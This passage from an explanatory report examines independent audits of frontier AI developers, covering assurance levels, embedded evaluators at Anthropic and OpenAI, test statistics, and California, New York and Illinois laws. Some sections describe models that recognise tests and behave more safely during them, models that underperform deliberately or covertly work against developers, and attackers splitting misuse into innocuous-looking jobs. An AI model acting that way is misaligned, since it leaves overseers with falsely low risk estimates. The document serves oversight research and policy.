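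Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the overall risk:

- The auditor examines the flagship model while attackers use a less protected one, as the hackers of 2026 did with Claude.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, like the small jobs that GTG-1002 gave Claude Code.
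- The public service is well defended, but the weights behind it are easy to steal.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors need to see much more than a customer does. With "black-box" access, they can only send requests and read the answers. "White-box" access includes the weights and the model's internal activity, and "grey-box" access lies between the two. Auditors also need versions of the model without safeguards, records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff.

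Companies can protect their secrets by having auditors work on the premises with monitored laptops, or by dividing sensitive material among several auditors. Auditors also need to keep their tests private, because a company that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

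### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They don't rate the company's safety, since an auditor could be highly confident that its practices are unsafe.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, some internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
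| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its own release gate | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
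| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, because only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms control treaties and suggest that it could one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

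The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. The audits that were practical at that time would therefore detect carelessness more reliably than deception.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a leading developer, and time and skilled auditors are probably scarcer than money.

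Conclusions also go out of date. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview described a version that Anthropic replaced within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year, carrying out another review at every major release or incident, and monitoring the live service automatically. An audit's conclusion would lapse when one of its stated assumptions stopped being true.

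### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing is the closest precedent, because accountants examine companies' confidential information and publish conclusions that investors rely on. But accountants apply agreed rules and can check a company's books against its bank statements. AI auditors have few settled standards, and no outside record can confirm that a model is safe.

Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest that AI auditors could easily share. The audited company usually pays the auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard frauds, both notorious audit failures, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They add that the profession still struggled with such conflicts after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American reform that followed Enron.

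The conflict could be worse in AI because there are so few frontier developers. An accounting firm with 100 equal clients loses 1% of its revenue when one leaves, while an AI auditor with four equal clients would lose 25%. The other three developers might well hear why the client left.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait a set period before moving between auditing and the industry. An AAL-2 auditor would also need several sources of income. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. A new body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies.

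METR already accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies because a developer that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next assessment.

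### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks.

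The remit covers Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management, and METR writes its own assessments within it. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Anthropic still decides whether to release a model.

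METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. Its staff had begun work there on 12 August, before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

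Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions noted in the text. Giving auditors deeper access may well make heavy redaction more common, because the most revealing evidence is often what a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

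The other November document was more of a test of METR's independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A company has little reason to publish such a doubt about itself, and Anthropic could not prevent METR from publishing it.

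Under the January standard, this work is closest to AAL-2 in its length and access, but it covers a much narrower subject. Both documents concern the automation of AI research, so they provide almost no evidence about misuse. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

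### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Who chooses the scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI and Apollo Research agreed on four claims to test |
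| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI permits a selection of tests and decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and correct their training | The work mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

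Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff who take part but does not pay Transluce. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce will report the refusal and explain how it affected the conclusions.

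OpenAI has more control than Anthropic over what its assessors publish. It can request redactions of confidential information, though Apollo Research's terms don't allow a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish the results. These terms could keep the most important discoveries from the public, although the assessors can explain how the restrictions limited their conclusions.

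OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. But if the delay lasts beyond a model's launch, customers start using the model before they hear about the problem.

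The rights that OpenAI has granted do not include the power to stop a release. Transluce can take disputes about access and redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's management. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, which the public won't see, and can decide what to do with them.

Critics mostly objected that the programme did less than OpenAI had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought it fell far short, and Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's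 part looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that is true, the refusal is a sign of independence, but an auditor would normally have to disclose a possible sale as a financial interest.

The subjects are well chosen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends starting with how companies monitor and restrict the AI agents they use internally and with whether their models behave as intended. Outsiders can't study these things through a public service. But it also recommends continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every quarter, which a six-week pilot does not provide. As at Anthropic, people worried about fraud or hacking by users will learn little from this work.

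### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. The refusals are evidence that the model's safeguards work, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many failures the auditor could have missed by luck.

If the model fails on a fraction p of such requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

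(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about one in 1,000 for 3,000 clean tests. If users send a million similar requests, the result is compatible with as many as 1,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, an auditor would need about three million clean tests. Software can run that many simple requests, but no team of virologists could grade three million answers about laboratory work.

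The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If the auditor wrote 100 requests and reworded each 30 times, the model might treat all 30 versions of a request alike. In the worst case, the 3,000 tests provide only as much information as 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million requests.

Hostile users create a bigger problem because they search for failures, and random tests don't measure how often a search succeeds. If each attempt independently had a one in 1,000 chance of working, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better because they learn from each refusal. Once one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, the failure rate in the auditor's sample is almost unrelated to the failure rate among attackers.

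For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work like penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. Penetration testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones instead of working through a checklist. Such an auditor can report how many hours a skilled team spent looking for weaknesses, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, though the usefulness of that figure depends on the team being as inventive as real attackers.

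### Abilities that tests miss

Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness, because they can miss some of its abilities. Better instructions, better tools or more attempts often raise a score. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it had relatively little time and expected that more effort would have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A decision to release a model needs an upper bound on its ability, and a low score from a rushed test gives only a lower bound.

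Giving testers more time would help, but each extra week costs the developer sales and may let a competitor launch first. Auditors inside the company could avoid much of this delay by starting before the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to start early. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before release, when a company's staff may already have been using the model for months. Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

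Some models also recognise when someone is testing them, which is called evaluation awareness. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI has found that it affects how models behave. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, auditors will underestimate how often it assists misuse. Suppose a model complies with one in 100 real attacks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and refuses all of those. An auditor who ran 3,000 tests would expect to see about three failures instead of 30, and would report a rate ten times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in that rate without correcting it.

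Auditors can make tests look more like ordinary use, for example by basing them on real conversations. With deeper access, they can also read the model's reasoning and examine its internal activity for signs that it has noticed the test or is deliberately underperforming. AAL-2 includes such checks, while an AAL-1 auditor has fewer ways to make them. None of these methods is certain to work, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

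### The charge of false reassurance

Some critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none because it makes people trust a company more than they should. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

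Critics are right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their regulator can order it to change its practices. Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement. Only a statute, such as the audit law that Illinois passed in 2026, can require a company to have an audit. METR once described its work more modestly than Anthropic's comparison suggests. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability".

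The best reply is that an audit is falsely reassuring only if its conclusion goes beyond its evidence, and that auditors can prevent this by stating what they examined, what the company withheld and what they could not rule out. METR did much of this in its November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote in September. It told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, which is not what one would expect from an evaluator that simply protected its host. Without METR, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own account.

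This reply works better for specialists than for everyone else. Financial auditors have explained for decades that they don't guarantee the absence of fraud, but much of the public still believes they do. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap". Many people will similarly read "independently evaluated" as "safe", whatever the report says about its assurance level. This risk is greatest when the company writes the summary, so an auditor should insist on approving any sentence the company writes about the result.

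An honest report also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's own assessors, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could partly address this concern by publishing its response to each finding before it releases the model. Customers would then know if it released the model against the auditors' advice.

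## California's vetoed bill of 2024 and Illinois's audit law of 2026

Evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation, but a legislature can make audits compulsory. In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required them, but the governor vetoed it. State legislators then largely stopped trying to forbid dangerous releases and settled for making companies publish how they manage the danger. In 2026 Illinois enacted the first American law to require audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, though it is much milder than the California bill.

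### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by retraining a covered model, if the retraining took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

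The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and disasters of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which served as a simple test of marginal risk.

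Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. The protocol had to include tests for dangerous abilities that accounted for other people modifying the model, for example by removing its safeguards. OpenAI later voluntarily tested gpt-oss in much the same way.

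Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

California's bill would have let developers decide whether to release a model without outside approval, but it would have legally required them to run their pre-release checks properly. A developer would have had up to 30 days after launch to send the state's Attorney General a signed statement of compliance. From January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents would have checked compliance once a year. The Attorney General could have read the full audit report, and the public would have seen a redacted version.

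Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction, for instance to take a model off the market. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. Those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model, and $100 million and $300 million for a billion-dollar training run.

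In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the bill to work mainly through publicity. Outsiders would read the protocols, repeat the tests and put pressure on companies that did badly. The state could go to court if the danger was serious enough.

### The governor's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, so a large model would face strict rules even when it performed basic functions. Finally, he feared the bill would harm innovation in California, which by his count was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

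Governor Newsom's objections to the bill were hard to satisfy together. Extending it to small models would have widened its coverage but added to the burden on innovation. He also wanted rules based on evidence, but the bill would have produced some of that evidence by requiring developers to keep test records that nobody else had, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone. On the day of the veto he also announced that he had enlisted AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

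### Whether a model can be safe or unsafe by itself

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a fuller version of Newsom's point about use. They argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing the setting in which people use it. Their example is a phishing email that tells the recipient to open a link before a deadline. The email is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link. The model has no access to that page, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. They don't mention SB 1047, but the argument applies to any law that relies on testing models.

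They allow a few exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. They had also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person pictured consented.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Later cases support his view. GTG-1002 gave Claude small jobs that looked like honest security work, and the dating-app studio's instructions looked like those of a legitimate companion app, so both cases fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account very well. Claude Mythos Preview doesn't fit it, because Anthropic could tell from its tests, without knowing who the attackers would be, that general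 release would give them working exploits for major software.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also less opposed to testing than their title suggests. They want outsiders to lead red teaming, because a developer that builds the best hacking tool it can from its own model must then admit to releasing a model that can hack. They would use the results to warn defenders, and they consider it much easier to catch misuse by monitoring accounts than to build safety into a model. An audit that checks a company's monitoring would therefore support an approach they favour. Their argument is a reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe, which is a danger with any audit law.

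More recent critics doubt that anyone can keep dangerous abilities from capable attackers. Rescorla (2026) writes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is not practical. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against a strategy of tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and adding safeguards. She thinks a serious attempt would fail and damage freedom, and prefers to make society more resilient. The argument is more persuasive than it was in 2024, now that an open model can match a closed one at hacking within months. But to prepare, defenders need to know which abilities are coming, and testing the best closed models is one of the few ways to find out.

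### Whether size is the right trigger

Narayanan and Kapoor thought policymakers had chosen 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by having a state agency update the figure every year from 2027. However, the bill itself set the $100 million minimum training cost, which would have changed only with inflation. The agency could not have extended the rules to a dangerous model that cost less to train, so Newsom was right about this gap.

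The case for a size threshold is that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the computing power needed for that ability halves every year. Two years later a developer can match it with 10²⁶ operations, and the law no longer applies. A fixed threshold would cover the companies that reach an ability first but miss many of those that copy it later. This makes it useful for giving warning, but much less useful for preventing the ability from spreading.

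Later laws have kept the computing-power threshold, including the one Newsom signed a year after his veto. The Illinois law counts the computing power used in the original training and in any later training by the developer, which makes the threshold harder to avoid. But the law applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for a wide range of tasks. It doesn't cover a specialised biology system, however much computing power went into the training, although such systems make fewer of the errors with genetic sequences that held back novices in the 2025 laboratory trial. Newsom had this kind of model in mind, and the laws that followed his veto still don't cover it.

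### What a requirement costs, and when it pays

Trade associations have also raised Newsom's worry about innovation in response to later bills. TechNet, which represents technology companies, argued that different state rules would complicate compliance without clearly improving safety. In a joint letter, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes both statements.

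SB 1047 would have applied directly to very few small developers or university laboratories, because few of them can spend $100 million on training one model. It could more plausibly have harmed them indirectly. The bill would have held developers responsible for the risk from modified copies of their models, so a company might have decided not to publish its weights. Researchers who rely on open models would then have lost access to models they could not afford to build.

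Whether a requirement is worth its cost depends on three quantities. It pays if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the requirement changes a release decision, H is the harm that the change averts, and C is the cost of the audit and any delay. The break-even chance is C/H.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. If the audit costs $1 million and a two-week delay costs another $9 million, a figure invented for this example, the requirement costs $10 million per release. If changing a release decision prevents $500 million in harm, the figure used in SB 1047, the requirement saves more than it costs when it changes more than one release decision in 50.

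| Case | Harm averted | Cost | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release would certainly have led to the harm | $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| Same, but the audit causes no delay | $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% |
| Release had a 10% chance of leading to the harm | $50 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Same, but attackers could do half the harm with another model | $25 million | $10 million | 40% |
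| Release would certainly have killed 1,000 people, at $10 million a life | $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% |

The range is so wide that either side can get the answer it wants by choosing the inputs. Someone who worries mostly about pandemics will find almost any audit worthwhile, and someone who expects attackers to switch models will find few that are. Delay matters more than the auditor's fee. If waiting two weeks cost a very large developer and its customers $600 million, the wait would not be justified even if it were certain to prevent $500 million of damage.

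Nobody has measured p, but the earlier cases suggest where it is high. A legal requirement would have changed little about Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already run the tests and acted on them. It could have changed a great deal about Grok's image editing if the law had required the feature to pass, because a cheap test would have found the fault. The gain is probably largest at companies that would not otherwise test and smallest at those that already bring in outside testers.

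Legislators have responded to the complaint about cost by exempting smaller companies from most duties. The largest developers have also changed their position. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that the right standards for outside testing were not yet obvious and that the field should work them out gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests and a power to block models that fail them. The Assembly committee reports both statements and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Companies of that size can easily afford an audit, so their support is weak evidence that smaller competitors could afford one too.

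### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the turn to disclosure

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), it also lets companies and the public report safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, protects employees who disclose serious dangers, allows the Attorney General to seek civil penalties, and requires a state department to recommend updates to the law every year.

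According to the Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 53*, the July 2025 version of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit of each large developer's compliance with its own safety protocol, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to develop. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. That September they also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee notes that developers with less than $500 million in revenue got a simpler reporting duty.

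In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a response to uncertainty. A legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which can inform stricter laws later. Verification is weak because, without an auditor, officials depend on what the company publishes, what its employees report and what has already gone wrong. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

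New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows the same model and takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Lawyers disagree about how it defines catastrophic risk. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that a risk must threaten at least 100 people to qualify, whereas Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats New York's definition as consistent with the 50-person threshold in California and Illinois. Both sources agree that New York does not require an audit.

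| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

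The three enacted laws are similar, which weakens TechNet's complaint about conflicting rules, at least for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues call state AI laws a patchwork, but Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

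### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to hire an auditor.

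A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, so although the fee can't depend on the result, the auditor still has the same conflict of interest as a financial auditor.

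The auditor may see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to test a model or examine its weights, and it sets no assurance level of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose, so a cautious company might offer little beyond documents and interviews.

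The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety, and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The company must publish a redacted copy and its own summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act does not require the auditor to approve the summary.

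State officials also receive the redacted copy. They can ask to see the report itself, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General read the unredacted report. Illinois officials may therefore find it hard to tell whether a company redacted something to protect its secrets or to avoid scrutiny.

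The auditor judges a company partly by standards the company wrote itself. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and risks from using models internally, but it does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are sufficient. A company could therefore pass its audit by following a weak plan, and developers' existing policies scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

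Much of the misuse of 2025 and 2026 would also fall outside the Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps of their intrusions, so their campaign would probably not have qualified even if it had caused enormous damage. Sexualised images and romance fraud are outside the definition. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, and by then a report would be of little use to defenders.

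However, the Act is stricter than SB 1047 on marginal risk. It excludes information only if people can already get it in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's open model gives the same ones. SB 1047 would have allowed that excuse if the rival's model was too small for the bill to cover. The Illinois rule makes it harder for successive developers to raise the risk in small steps, each pointing to the previous developer's model as justification.

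Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined for failing to follow its own framework as well as for skipping the audit. For the smallest company that qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is unlikely to outweigh the value of an early launch, and bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

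The Act also has a federal safe harbour. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer that declares it will follow that document counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it does so, and if it breaks the federal rules, it violates the Illinois Act too. The federal document must require independent audits and have incident-reporting rules at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A purely voluntary federal programme would not qualify, though some bills before Congress might if they passed.

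### What a company must do before each release

A company can release a model without waiting for the yearly audit. It can launch the model in February, have its compliance audited in December and publish the report in January. Anthropic announced four successive Mythos models between April and November 2026, so an auditor who arrived that December would have been looking back at three models the company had already superseded.

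The Act requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may provide this information in its system card. If no outsider tested the model, the developer complies by disclosing that.

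Nobody has to read the report before the launch, and bad results don't block the launch. The Act restricts deployment at most indirectly. If a company's framework promises not to deploy a model above some risk threshold and the company deploys one anyway, it has violated the Act, and an auditor should notice within a year or so. But the company can change the framework before deploying, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

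From January 2027, large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, although the requirement to have one looks more like a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

In the break-even example, an audit that costs $1 million a year and delays nothing would break even with only a 2% chance of changing a decision in a way that averted $50 million of expected harm. It has almost no chance of changing the release under review, which has already happened. The benefit has to come from the next release, if the company tests more carefully because it expects an audit or fixes a fault that the last audit found. The Act also covers models that are never released, which a release gate would miss. Large developers must send the state summaries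 of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

### California's rules for auditors

An audit requirement achieves little without competent auditors. Latham & Watkins warn that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that one of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

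The other law, SB 813, covers "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as skilled at assessing the risks of AI systems. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing these organisations and procedures for suspending them. They may charge companies market rates for assessments, but not fees that depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. Companies have a modest reason to volunteer, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider the fact that the system went through an audit, though that doesn't settle the case.

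Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and his office presents the bill as California taking the lead because Washington is unable or unwilling to act. The organisation Fathom sponsored the bill, and supporters included the Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance argued that technical rules written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, and that a standing body that can revise the rules would be better.

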